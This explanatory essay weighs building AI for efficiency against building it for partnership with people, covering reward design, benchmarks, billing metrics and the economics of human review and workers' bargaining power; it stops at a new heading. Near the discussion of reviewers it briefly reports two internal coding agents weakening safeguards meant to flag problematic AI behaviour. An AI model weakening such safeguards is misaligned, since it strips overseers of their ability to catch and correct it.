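# Building AI for efficiency or for partnership with people: what developers optimise and what follows

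## What it means to optimise an AI system for efficiency or for partnership

An AI system's objective is the quantity its developers build it to increase, such as the reward it collects in training or a figure that a manager checks every week. An efficiency objective compares the system's output with the resources used to produce it, and counts human involvement as one of the resources to reduce. A partnership objective measures what a person and the system achieve together, and sometimes also what the person understands, controls or learns along the way.

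A company that wants an AI system to help answer its customers can score the system on the share of conversations it closes without a human, or on the share of customers' problems that the system and the company's service workers solve between them. An engineer working to the first score will try to keep conversations away from the staff, while one working to the second will try to make the system spot conversations it is about to mishandle, pass them on early and give the worker a decent summary. How much this difference matters depends largely on how many conversations are hard. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) describes this only loosely, saying that many requests are straightforward and "a meaningful share" involve goals that depend on one another or actions that change the company's records.

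Economists who study such systems treat a job as a bundle of tasks, each a unit of work that a person or a machine can do. A service worker, for example, looks up orders, explains the returns policy, decides on refunds and calms people down. Automation means a machine takes over a task that workers used to do, and displacement is the fall in demand for workers in that task. Augmentation means a tool makes workers more productive or more capable at tasks they still do. Automating a task can leave workers with most of their job. Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, gives the example of radiologists. AI may read mammograms better than they do, but a standard US database of occupations lists 26 other tasks for the job, such as comforting a worried patient.

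Older software mostly took over what economists call routine tasks. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) explains that these tasks follow explicit rules that a programmer can write down. An AI agent goes further, carrying out a task over many steps with little or no instruction along the way and using tools such as a customer database or a refund function. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts agents, which talk to customers themselves, with AI that drafts a reply for a service worker, who decides what to send.

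### Four places where someone chooses the objective

**The training reward.** Developers shape many of today's agents by reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The system acts and receives a number, called the reward, based on criteria that someone has to write down. The training procedure then adjusts the system so that actions with a higher expected total reward become more likely.

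Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, did so at Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, for an agent that handles complaints about late, damaged or missing food. The agent practised on a user simulator, a language model that plays the part of the customer. Before a rescaling step, the reward for each turn of the conversation was

$$R_{\text{satisfaction}} + R_{\text{conduct}} - \lambda \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{voucher}]$$

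where the first term is the simulated customer's satisfaction at the end, the second is another model's verdict on how well the agent behaved in that turn, and the last subtracts a penalty λ whenever the agent offers a voucher. With λ at zero, the trained agent gave vouchers in 38.8% of conversations. A fixed penalty cut this to 24.6%, and satisfaction slipped from 2.60 to 2.52 on a five-point scale. The researchers then let the penalty adjust during training according to how far the agent was from a budget of 30%. The agent ended slightly over budget, at 30.8%, with the highest satisfaction of all, 2.74. Since a language model gave those ratings, they are weak evidence about real diners. They are better evidence that one term in a reward can move an agent's conduct a long way.

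If "hands the customer to a human" replaced the voucher in this example, the same arithmetic would train the agent to hold on to conversations, and λ would determine how strongly. *RL-ADA* (2026), a training framework for company dialogue agents, mentions an "escalation cost" for passing a conversation to a human, which each deployment can tune. Its designers chose their reward values from early observations of whether training stayed stable, and have yet to test how much the results depend on them. A developer who wanted a partner would instead give the reward after the human worker had finished, based on whether the customer's problem was solved. This reward takes more resources to compute because training must include a worker or a believable simulation of one.

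Omissions from a reward also affect how an agent behaves. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), professional assessors read 674 answers from a support agent and found, among other faults, that it ignored customers' frustration. The researchers turned such findings into weighted penalties. The agent's hallucination score, which also counted some breaches of the company's rules, was 26.7 under the simplest reward and 8.1 under one with those penalties. Other changes to the reward account for part of the drop.

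A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare systems and decide what to fix next. A common benchmark for service agents is τ-bench (tau, for tool, agent and user). As *Counsel* (2026) describes it, the agent talks to a simulated customer, and a program then checks that the company's database is in the correct state and that the agent gave any required confirmation, such as a price. This test is objective and cheap to run, but it doesn't take the service worker into account.

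Its successor, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), includes a phone-support test in which the simulated customer has to act on the agent's advice, for example by toggling airplane mode or restarting the phone. The agent succeeds if the fault is fixed. In another version, the agent controlled everything, including the customer's phone. Success on a single attempt was around 20 percentage points lower when the agent had to guide the customer. The models date from early 2025, so the size of the gap is out of date, but a developer who looked only at the solo score would not have known the gap existed. Even the harder version does not measure whether the customer learns how to fix the phone next time.

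Companies that sell AI systems need a measure to bill by. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, reports a "resolution rate" for its agent Fin, the percentage of conversations that Fin resolves without human involvement, and charges $0.99 for each resolution. A customer who reads Fin's answer and leaves without asking for more help counts as an "assumed resolution". This includes frustrated customers, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation on, in which case Intercom doesn't charge. Intercom also doesn't charge if Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer never replies. A product team that tuned Fin on resolution rate alone would therefore have a reason to favour answering over asking clarifying questions, although Intercom partly corrects for this by deducting the resolution if the customer returns to the same conversation.

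Product measures can change without any change in the underlying model. Intercom's *Understanding Fin outcomes* announced that from March 12, 2026 the company would bill for "outcomes", which include a handoff to a human where the client has designed the procedure to end in one. Fin can now succeed by gathering the facts and passing the case to a worker. The definition of the resolution rate did not change, so a handoff still does not raise it. Clients who track the resolution rate will therefore want Fin set up differently from those who track outcomes.

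A firm that deploys an AI system has its own measures of success, and these may conflict. In August 2024 Alibaba ran an experiment on its shopping site Taobao with 647 service workers and 680,676 chats. About half the workers supervised an AI agent on a small class of standard chats and took over when it failed; the others handled every chat themselves. Wang and colleagues found that chats got shorter with the agent and repeat contacts barely changed, but customers' ratings of the chats open to the agent fell substantially. A manager who tracked only chat length would call the agent a success and miss the fall in ratings.

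A chat can be closed without the customer's problem being solved. In the same data, customers contacted Taobao again about the same issue within seven days in 43% of all chats.

### Where the two objectives agree, and where they part

A good partner saves time, so optimising for partnership often favours the same design as optimising for efficiency. Brynjolfsson similarly argues that, across the economy, automation and augmentation can both raise labour productivity, the value of output per hour worked.

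Some of the apparent conflict between efficiency and partnership comes from careless measurement. Suppose 100 customers write in. System A solves 70 problems alone and passes the other 30 to a worker without notes, and the worker solves 15 of them. System B solves 50 alone and passes on the other 50 early, with a summary, and the worker solves 45. A solves more problems without a human, but more are solved in total with B, 95 compared with 85. If each conversation passed on costs $3 of the worker's time, labour costs $90 with A and $150 with B, so B's ten extra solutions cost $6 each. If an unsolved problem costs the company more than $6 in repeat calls and lost business, B is also cheaper overall, and cost alone would justify choosing it.

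Better accounting does not settle every case, because the two objectives put different values on what the person gets out of the work. Under an efficiency objective, the worker's extra 20 conversations in system B count against it, and better results may or may not make up for them. Under a partnership objective, those conversations may be valuable in themselves if workers get good at the job by handling hard cases. Similarly, an explanation that leaves the customer better informed counts only as a longer chat under an efficiency objective, unless it prevents another one. Letting a worker stop a refund before it goes out also slows the system down. The errors this catches can justify the delay under an efficiency objective, but some partnership objectives would justify it regardless, because they include human control as part of the result.

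None of this guarantees that a person and an AI working together will outperform the better of the two working alone. Researchers call that gain synergy, and only experiments can establish whether a pair achieves it.

### Two old ambitions

Both objectives are older than the technology that now makes the choice practical. In 1957, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider recorded how he spent his working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, which included finding information, plotting graphs and converting other people's figures into comparable form. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) proposed giving this preparatory work to computers. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while the computer would do the routine work quickly enough that a person could think with it as with "a colleague whose competence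 supplements your own".

Licklider distinguished this from automation that had fallen short of its goal, where "the men who remain are there more to help than to be helped". That description fits someone who watches over an AI agent on Taobao fairly well. He also conceded that machines would probably outdo the human brain at most things eventually. He expected partnership to be the best arrangement until then, which might take 10 years or 500.

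Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, built a research programme on a similar idea. Engelbart (1963), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, an edited-down version of his report of the year before, defined augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, comprehend it and find solutions, so comprehension was part of the output. He wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person, tools, language and methods of work. He imagined a writing machine that could copy passages from old drafts with the stroke of a stylus. Its value would come mainly from letting the writer put down thoughts in any order and rearrange them afterwards, a different way of composing, rather than from faster typing. Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, treats the two men as founders of rival traditions, with the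 computer as a teammate in one and a tool in the other. They agreed on the objective, however, since both judged the machine by what a person could do with it.

Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed a different measure of progress. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes his 2005 claim that real human-level AI would imply that "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay could be automated". He wanted to replace Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for human in conversation with an "employment test", which would measure the fraction of ordinary jobs that machines could do acceptably. His sample list of jobs, reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*, runs from dishwasher and roofer's helper to paralegal and marriage counsellor. Nilsson was not forecasting layoffs. As MIRI's *What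 is AGI?* (2013) points out, his test asks whether the jobs could be automated, whether or not anyone automates them. Still, a tool that made every paralegal twice as good at the job without automating it would not raise the score.

The current debate over which ambition developers should pursue has three main positions. The first is that they should build AI to do whole tasks by itself, as well and as cheaply as possible. Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, call this programme dominant in Silicon Valley, and its supporters see it as the way to growth and prosperity. The second position, which Unger and Narayanan share with Brynjolfsson, is that developers should put far more effort into AI that makes people more capable, partly because workers whom machines can replace lose their bargaining power (the "Turing Trap" of Brynjolfsson's title). The third is that the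 design of the system determines much less than either camp supposes, because what happens to workers depends on the economy around it.

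## The case for optimising AI to do the work by itself

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition resembles Nilsson's employment test but is stricter, since the systems must work autonomously and do the job better than people. The charter also commits OpenAI to making AGI benefit everyone, so the company evidently expected autonomous machines to be good for the people they outperform.

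OpenAI has since softened its tone. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes principles from April 2026 that focus less on a future AGI and more on the present. Elsewhere, OpenAI argues that people will matter more as AI improves, because someone has to decide "what is worth doing".

Mechanize, a start-up, launched in April 2025 to enable "the full automation of all work", as its co-founder Tamay Besiroglu put it in a post quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mechanize Aims for 'Automation of All Work'*. Its product is simulated workplaces where an AI agent can practise a job, with tests that score how well it did. Mechanize sees the world's wages as its potential market. AIM Research's *This AI Startup Isn't Helping Workers It's Planning To Replace Them* puts these at about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide.

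### Human time as the limit on growth

The economic argument starts from a difference between machines and people. An economy can build more machines whenever it invests, but it can't build more workers. A textbook formula for output shows why this matters:

$$Y = A\,K^{1/3}L^{2/3}$$

Here K stands for machines and buildings, L for labour and A for the level of technology. If only people can supply the labour, doubling K multiplies output by the cube root of 2, a gain of about 26%, and the next 26% requires twice as much additional capital. If machines can supply the labour too, doubling them doubles both K and L, so output doubles. The economy can then reinvest and double output again. As AIM Research summarises the argument, automated labour would also contribute to innovation, so all the main inputs could keep up with growth.

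Partial automation limits how much output per person can grow. If agents take over 90% of the hours in a job and a person still has to do the other 10%, output per person can rise tenfold at most, however fast and cheap the agents get. At 99% the limit is a hundredfold, and it disappears only at 100%. This is why supporters of full automation care so much about removing the last bit of human involvement, which a partnership objective might keep on purpose.

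The gains can spread beyond the firms that automate. Where firms compete, lower costs lead to lower prices, so even people whose jobs AI doesn't affect pay less for legal advice or software.

Software is a good test of this because developers took up agents early. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) summarises a study of more than 700 software firms, in which agents significantly increased the code that developers produced but not the software that the firms shipped. Slashdot's editors filed the story under "human-review-bottleneck". That fits the claim that human time is the scarce input, and a supporter of full automation would conclude that firms should drop human review. This argument depends on whether agents' work is now good enough to ship unchecked.

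Human time and computing power are both scarce. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) valued the median researcher's use of agents in October at $2,400 a day at list prices. For a researcher at the 90th percentile, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives $23,000. In the same report's survey, the median researcher would hypothetically have given up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep these agents. Both answers show that researchers value the agents highly. They also suggest that researchers value computing power at least as much as colleagues, so removing people from the work would leave chips and electricity as the limit.

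The growth argument also leaves open who would get the income. If a machine can do everything a worker does, the worker can charge no more than the machine costs, and the rest goes to whoever owns the machines. Mechanize drew fierce criticism over this. The Algorithmic Bridge's *New AI Startup Wants to Take Your Job 'as Fast as Possible'* quotes the journalist Kevin Roose, usually an optimist about AI, who complained that the company had "no novel policy proposals" to ease the transition. Lower prices do little for someone who has lost a wage, so anyone arguing for automating all work has to explain what people without wages would live on.

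### Work that a program can check

By October 2026 hobbyists were using AI to rebuild the source code that programmers had written for commercial video games, working from the finished programs that players buy. This used to take teams of volunteers years. *Decompilation on Steroids* (TechSpot, 2026) explains that the job suits agents because software can check the result against the original. In the strictest form, the agent writes source code, converts it into machine instructions and compares these with the game's own. If they differ, it tries again, and nobody has to read the failed attempts.

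This would count as a success under an efficiency objective. But on October 15 the hobbyist site decomp.dev announced that it was closing and blamed AI for breaking the community side of the work, as 404 Media reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026). The volunteers had apparently wanted a community as well as the code.

The same kind of comparison can serve as a reward in training. A developer can run thousands of attempts overnight without paying anyone to grade them, so this reward is much cheaper to compute than one for partnership. An automatic check also makes an unreliable agent useful. If an agent succeeds half the time and its attempts are independent, there is a seven in eight chance that at least one of three attempts will succeed, and a program can pick out a successful one so that a person doesn't have to read all three. In practice the gain is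 smaller, because an agent that fails a task once will often fail it again.

This helps explain why AI has advanced unevenly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers. Developers find it harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, included such work in its evaluations for *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

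Unger and Narayanan stress a different reason why coding came first. Public code repositories record every step programmers took to make a piece of software, and AI systems have nothing comparable to learn from in law and medicine. If the main obstacle is missing records, companies that collect them, as Mercor does, could make AI capable of work in other professions fairly soon. If the main obstacle is checking the work, progress there will be slower, because no program can determine whether a contract was wise. METR's results don't settle which obstacle matters more, because philosophers rarely publish their discarded drafts, so philosophy lacks these records too.

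Even in mathematics, where automatic checking works best, people still have some work to do. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a batch of mathematical results with formal versions of many of the proofs, which a program can verify line by line. The next day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Proof checkers are designed to catch such errors, and most professions have no equivalent tool.

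### How much agents finish unaided

Autonomous agents have favourable conditions at the leading AI companies, which have expert users, plenty of computing power and a great deal of code. Three of these companies have published figures on their own work. OpenAI's come from *Research acceleration*, and The Rundown AI reports Anthropic's. Google DeepMind's assessment is in Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the assessment's main figure is that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

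| Company | What the figure counts | Earlier in 2026 | Latest in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delegated research tasks of 2–4 human hours that agents finished without help | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| OpenAI | Delegated research tasks of 4–8 human hours that agents finished without help | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Anthropic | AI research and development work that its model Claude led | under 1% (February) | 26% (August) |
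| Google DeepMind | Code changes that no person steered or contributed to | no figure | about 12% (October) |

The companies' results may be closer than they look, because OpenAI counts only tasks that researchers chose to hand over. If a team delegated 26 of every 100 tasks and its agents finished 46% of those alone, the agents would complete about 12 without help and a person would be involved in the other 88. Anthropic's figure includes supervised work, because Claude "leads" a task when it does most of it from a broad instruction while a person oversees it.

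The success rate of OpenAI's agents rose steeply, but better models may not account for all of the increase. The company cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, and a team that learns which jobs its agents can handle will get a higher success rate even if the agents stay the same. Success also varied by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Automatic checking can't fully explain this gap, because engineers can test that code automatically too.

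Kahn (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had still needed at least one human intervention.

It is less clear how much all this speeds up the research itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of this. But it had no controlled comparison, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration in its own AI research.

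Benchmark scores imply that AI agents can complete much longer tasks than they do inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found that, for tasks agents complete 80% of the time, the length implied by benchmarks was 33 times the length at OpenAI and 41 times the length at Google. Naam attributes the difference to the messiness of real work. A developer who tunes for benchmarks may therefore overestimate how soon an agent can work without people.

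### Whether a more capable agent is also a better partner

Supporters of autonomy can argue that developers hardly need to choose between it and partnership. A model that knows more and reasons better will also write better drafts and catch more of a colleague's mistakes, so work on autonomous agents should improve collaborative tools as well.

OpenAI's experience gives this some support. In interviews for *Research acceleration*, researchers attributed a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra to people. They said the coding agent Codex had helped generate key insights about training for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. They also complained about agents' poor research judgment and "AI slop". Anthropic describes a case in which Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. A developer with a partnership objective would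 want much the same behaviour.

However, some abilities that matter in a partner add little to a model's score when it works alone. Unger and Narayanan give the example of speed. People could delegate work to a colleague who left the room for 20 minutes to think about every question, but they could not hold a conversation with them. A benchmark that scores only the final answer may still favour a model that behaves this way.

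They also imagine a world without open-source software, in which developers had trained coding agents to produce finished programs directly, with no source code. Such an agent might be as capable as today's, but programmers could not read, correct or build on its work, and Unger and Narayanan expect it would replace them. The example is persuasive because the two kinds of agent could get the same score on any test that only runs the program. General capability probably carries over to collaboration where the partner needs knowledge and reasoning, but it carries over less well to speed and legibility. *τ²-Bench* found a similar weakness when agents had to guide a customer instead of doing everything themselves.

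### When a reviewer makes the result worse

Partnership may also lower quality. A person who reviews an AI system's answers will correct some errors and spoil some good answers, and as the system improves there are fewer errors to correct and more good answers to spoil. If the system is right with probability *a*, and the reviewer fixes a share *c* of its errors and spoils a share *s* of its correct answers, review helps only if

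$$c(1-a) > s\,a$$

A reviewer might fix 60% of an AI system's errors and spoil 4% of its correct answers. If the system gets 800 of 1,000 answers right, the reviewer fixes 120 and spoils 32, a gain of 88. If a better system gets 950 right, the same reviewer fixes 30 and spoils 38, leaving 8 fewer correct answers than with no review. Some experiments have found that human review lowers accuracy.

The argument is sound, but it applies only where the system is already very good. An agent that fails at half of its research tasks leaves a reviewer plenty to fix. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer checks every answer. Suppose the better system could flag 100 doubtful answers that contained 40 of its 50 errors. A reviewer who saw only those would fix 24 and spoil about two, so the two together would make fewer errors than the system alone. This requires a system that can predict its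 own errors fairly well, and a developer who scored only its unaided accuracy would have little reason to build one.

Companies also keep people in the process to prevent harm. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. A reviewer who could stop a change like that might be worth paying even if they slightly lowered the average quality of the code.

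## The case for building AI to work with people

The growth argument leaves open who would get the income if machines did all the work, and Brynjolfsson starts from this problem. He agrees that a fully automated economy could in principle share its output widely. But people whose work was no longer needed would be in a weak position to object if the machines' owners later decided to share less.

### The Turing Trap

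Suppose a technician's work is worth $100 an hour to an airline, and nobody else can do it. The airline would pay up to $100 to keep her. If a machine can do the same work for $30 an hour, she can't ask for more than $30. If the airline instead buys a tool that doubles the value of her work but does nothing without her, the most it would pay her rises to $200, less the cost of the tool. Brynjolfsson argues that machines that imitate people tend to lower the pay a worker can ask for, while machines that extend what people can do tend to raise it.

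The main thing workers can withhold is their knowledge. Brynjolfsson draws on the theory of incomplete contracts, in which bargaining power comes from owning something the business can't do without. A worker's know-how is such an asset, and her employer can't own it while it exists only in her head. Once the company has turned it into software, it can own and copy it. Economic power then moves towards the owners, and political power often follows. The Turing Trap is the resulting equilibrium, in which people without power have no way to improve their position.

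History gives Brynjolfsson's argument some support. Median wages have grown more than tenfold since 1820, which he takes as a sign that technology has mostly augmented labour. An employer will pay more for a worker with a bulldozer than for one with a shovel. Jet engines let each pilot carry passengers much farther in an hour, and demand for flights grew so much that the number of pilots rose. But he warns that newer technologies may not follow this pattern.

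He also thinks imitation is the less ambitious goal. In his thought experiment, Daedalus, the craftsman of Greek legend, builds machines that do every job in ancient Greece, from herding sheep and making pots to chanting over the sick. The Greeks get a life of leisure and plenty of the goods they already make, but their health and living standards stay far below ours, because most of the value created since then has come from goods and services that did not exist in their time.

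This argument holds only if machines do just the jobs people already do. Daedalus's machines copied shepherds and potters, so they would never have discovered antibiotics, but an AI system that does research might. Brynjolfsson's diagram of the possibilities has a large region for new tasks that people can do with machines' help, but none for new tasks that machines do alone. That omission was reasonable in 2022 but is harder to defend now that AI systems produce new mathematics. The bargaining argument still holds and becomes more pressing, because people would have even less to withhold from the owners of machines that could invent.

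Whether a machine imitates people is also a poor guide to whether it weakens workers. A system that reads mammograms better than any radiologist does more than imitate one, but it still takes over the task. In the airline example, the technician's pay depends on whether the airline can manage without her, regardless of how the machine does the work.

### Why a helpful tool may not be pro-worker

*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) sets a stricter test, under which a technology is pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Expertise earns a high wage only if some valuable activity requires it and few people have it. For example, school crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but the guards typically earn around $40,000 a year and the controllers about $145,000,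 mainly because almost any able-bodied adult can learn a crossing guard's job in one to three days.

The three economists sort technologies into five categories by their effects on output per hour, the value of expertise, and labour's share of income (the part that goes to workers instead of the owners of capital).

| Category | Example | Output per hour | Value of expertise | Labour's share | Pro-worker? |
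|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Rises | May rise or fall | Little change | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster electric stripper | Rises | May rise or fall | Little change | Ambiguous |
| Automation | A robot that installs cable | Rises | Falls | Falls | No |
| Expertise-levelling | An oximeter that lets a medical technician measure blood oxygen | Rises | Rises for newcomers, may fall for incumbents | May rise or fall | Ambiguous |
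| New task-creating | Ethernet and fibre optics, which electricians had to learn to install | Rises | Rises | Rises | Yes |

The electric cable stripper fails the test because its effect on demand for electricians' work depends on how customers respond to lower prices. Suppose it doubles the number of installations an electrician can finish in a day, and lower prices lead customers to order 50% more. The trade then needs 25% fewer days of electricians' work. If orders triple instead, the trade needs 50% more. The tool is equally helpful in both cases, so no one can predict from its helpfulness what will happen to electricians' wages.

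New tasks avoid this problem because they create demand for new kinds of expertise. Acemoglu and colleagues distinguish new tasks from an increase in the amount of work. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, most in warehouses and delivery, but newcomers could learn the work quickly and the pay was low. Data science required training that few people had, and in 2024 the 246,000 data scientists in the United States had median earnings of $113,000.

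The historical case for new tasks is that automation has continued for more than two centuries without driving labour's share to zero. In the United States the share rose during the first eight decades of the twentieth century, and Acemoglu and colleagues regard new expert tasks as by far the largest counterweight to automation. More than six in ten American workers in 2018 had occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. The counterweight has been weaker lately. Labour's share of value added in US manufacturing fell from 74% in 1981 to 46% in 2016. After 1980, automation also mostly displaced production and clerical workers, while much of the new work was professional, technical or managerial and often required a degree. "Unambiguously pro-worker" therefore means good for workers as a group, and someone who has just lost a clerical job may not benefit.

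In the July essay *Automation Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn’t Have To*, Acemoglu (2026) argued that AI need not repeat the inequality of the past 40 years if society redirects it away from excessive automation. Other economists doubt that the concept of pro-worker AI can guide anyone. Gans says he does not know what it is, and Tadepalli (2026), in *There’s no such thing as pro-worker AI*, holds that the effects on labour are a property of the economy, not of the technology.

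### Three tools for an aircraft mechanic

Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate how much design could matter with three imagined AI tools for aircraft maintenance. The United States had 161,000 aircraft mechanics and technicians in 2024, with median pay of $79,000.

The Aviation Maintenance Automator collects data from cameras, microphones and thermal sensors on a worker's hard hat and tells the worker what to do next. Its sellers promise that "any kid with a screwdriver" can maintain an airliner. A person still does the job, but the airline has no reason to pay for skills it doesn't need. Mechanics' pay falls even if robots never manage the physical work, and even if the airline hires more people. Something similar happened to American taxi drivers once phones could find the route. Nearly anyone with a car could do the job, and between 2000 and 2018 the number of taxi drivers and chauffeurs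 rose by around 60% while their earnings fell relative to the average.

The AMT Assistant is a tool for trained airline mechanics and technicians. A technician uploads photographs, diagnostic data and notes, and the tool asks questions and recommends tests and procedures. It also completes the paperwork and generates practice cases, much as a flight simulator does for pilots. With its help, she can take on rare faults that used to be beyond her. Her junior colleagues can also take on jobs that used to go to veterans, which is good for them and for the airline but exposes the veterans to new competition. Because it levels expertise, the Assistant comes close to being pro-worker but does not clearly qualify.

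AMT Liftoff trains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft, first in a simulator and then on the job. Almost nobody does this work yet, so the trainees have no one to compete with, and Acemoglu and colleagues call the tool unequivocally pro-worker. They admit that such tools may be rare, but they don't discuss a problem with the example. Rocket companies create the demand for spacecraft mechanics, and Liftoff only makes it quicker to train them. If a new task-creating technology must generate demand for new expertise, the rocket fits the definition better than the training software.

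Some partnership objectives measure only team performance, such as the quality of the repairs that a novice technician and the tool complete together. The Automator might do very well on such an objective. An objective that also counted what the technician understood, decided and learned would favour the Assistant, so a developer who wants to help workers has to measure more than the joint result.

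Real products are harder to classify. Schneider Electric, an electrical services company, has an assistant that drafts maintenance recommendations for engineers and has reportedly halved the time they spend on reports. Acemoglu and colleagues expect it to increase demand for the engineers who use it, but they have no wage data. They tentatively approve of a search tool for US patent examiners, provided the examiners use it to make comparisons that weren't feasible before. If it only speeds up their existing work, it may simply save labour.

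In one comparison, Acemoglu and colleagues discuss two systems that are probably not very different technologically. Empowerment Companion is an AI assistant that coaches custodial workers through their tasks and checks the results with computer vision. Amazon Flex is the app through which Amazon hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute the difference between the two to intention, and they can't rule out that employers will find Empowerment Companion more profitable as a means of control.

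### How reliable an assistant has to be

Acemoglu and colleagues also argue that an automatic tool has to be nearly flawless to be useful, while a tool that works with people can make mistakes and still help. That argument should appeal even to a company with no interest in wages. Nobody would tolerate a spreadsheet that made up values or a robotic surgeon that froze during a bypass, but doctors diagnose better with a stethoscope even though it doesn't always settle the diagnosis.

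A made-up job shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a skilled person can do it without error for $60 of their time. They can also check an AI agent's attempt for $15, catching any mistake, and redo the job if they find one. A mistake that nobody catches costs $6,000, and the agent is free.

| How often the agent is right | Person alone | Person checks the agent | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
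| 50% | $60 | $45 | $3,000 |
| 90% | $60 | $21 | $600 |
| 99% | $60 | $15.60 | $60 |
| 99.9% | $60 | $15.06 | $6 |

The agent saves money with a checker if it is right more than 25% of the time, but without one it has to be right 99% of the time to match the person. The 25% is the cost of checking divided by the cost of doing the job. The argument is therefore correct for this job, but it depends on three of the numbers.

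Adding a checker saves money only if mistakes are expensive. If an uncaught error cost $100 instead of $6,000, an agent that was right 90% of the time would cost $10 a job alone and $21 with a checker. A company that sorts routine emails is closer to this case than to the surgeon's.

Checking also has to be cheap. At $50 a check, the agent would have to be right more than 83% of the time to be worth using, because checking would take the person almost as long as doing the job. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that current agents make checking harder. Developers and policymakers tell users to review, audit and double-check, but the mechanisms for doing so effectively are virtually absent, and extended use of automation wears down the skills that checking requires. Farsight, a magazine about the future, describes how this could leave understaffed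 firms overwhelmed by useless machine work that nobody has the capacity to verify.

Finally, the argument that Acemoglu and colleagues published in February 2026 depends on the agent making mistakes. In the table, dismissing the checker becomes cheaper once the agent is right about 99.75% of the time. At the success rates OpenAI reported for October, a checker is still well worth paying for, but those rates are rising fast, and the argument applies to fewer jobs with each improvement.

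Acemoglu expects the limits to last. In June, Fortune (2026) reported his estimate that companies will profitably automate only about 5% of tasks in the near term. In a July essay, translated into Chinese in Huxiu's *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026), he wrote that the reliability needed to automate whole jobs was still far off. He also pointed out that good technology can take decades to reach people. The dictation program Dragon NaturallySpeaking was 95% accurate in 1997, yet consumers got little from it over the next 20 years. He blames company takeovers, a poor fit with the market and compatibility problems. The example also weakens his case for collaborative tools. Dictation software is one, since its user corrects its errors, but needing less reliability than full automation did not make it widely useful. At 95% accuracy, the user has to find and correct about 15 wrong words in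 a 300-word letter.

Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, gives a different reason to doubt that better agents will quickly replace people. He argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, because whether organisations can use a system depends on more than its capability. A slower change would give workers time to adapt, but his argument does not show that a company should keep a human checker once its agent no longer needs one.

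Brynjolfsson's case holds even if agents are reliable, because he sees the danger growing as machines get better. Acemoglu's case rests partly on machines not being good enough to replace experts. According to Fortune (2026), Brynjolfsson found many of Acemoglu's projections on AI and productivity puzzling, yet in July 2026 both men signed a statement that Brynjolfsson had helped to organise. The Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026) quotes the statement's call to steer AI "in a direction that complements humans and benefits society".

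The aircraft tools show how one of the two arguments can fail while the other still holds. A novice using the Automator can't tell when it is wrong, so it has to be nearly perfect. A trained technician can catch the Assistant's mistakes, which gives the airline a selfish reason to keep paying for training. If the tools stopped making mistakes, the airline would lose that reason, but the technicians would still need their wages.

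### Agents that show their work

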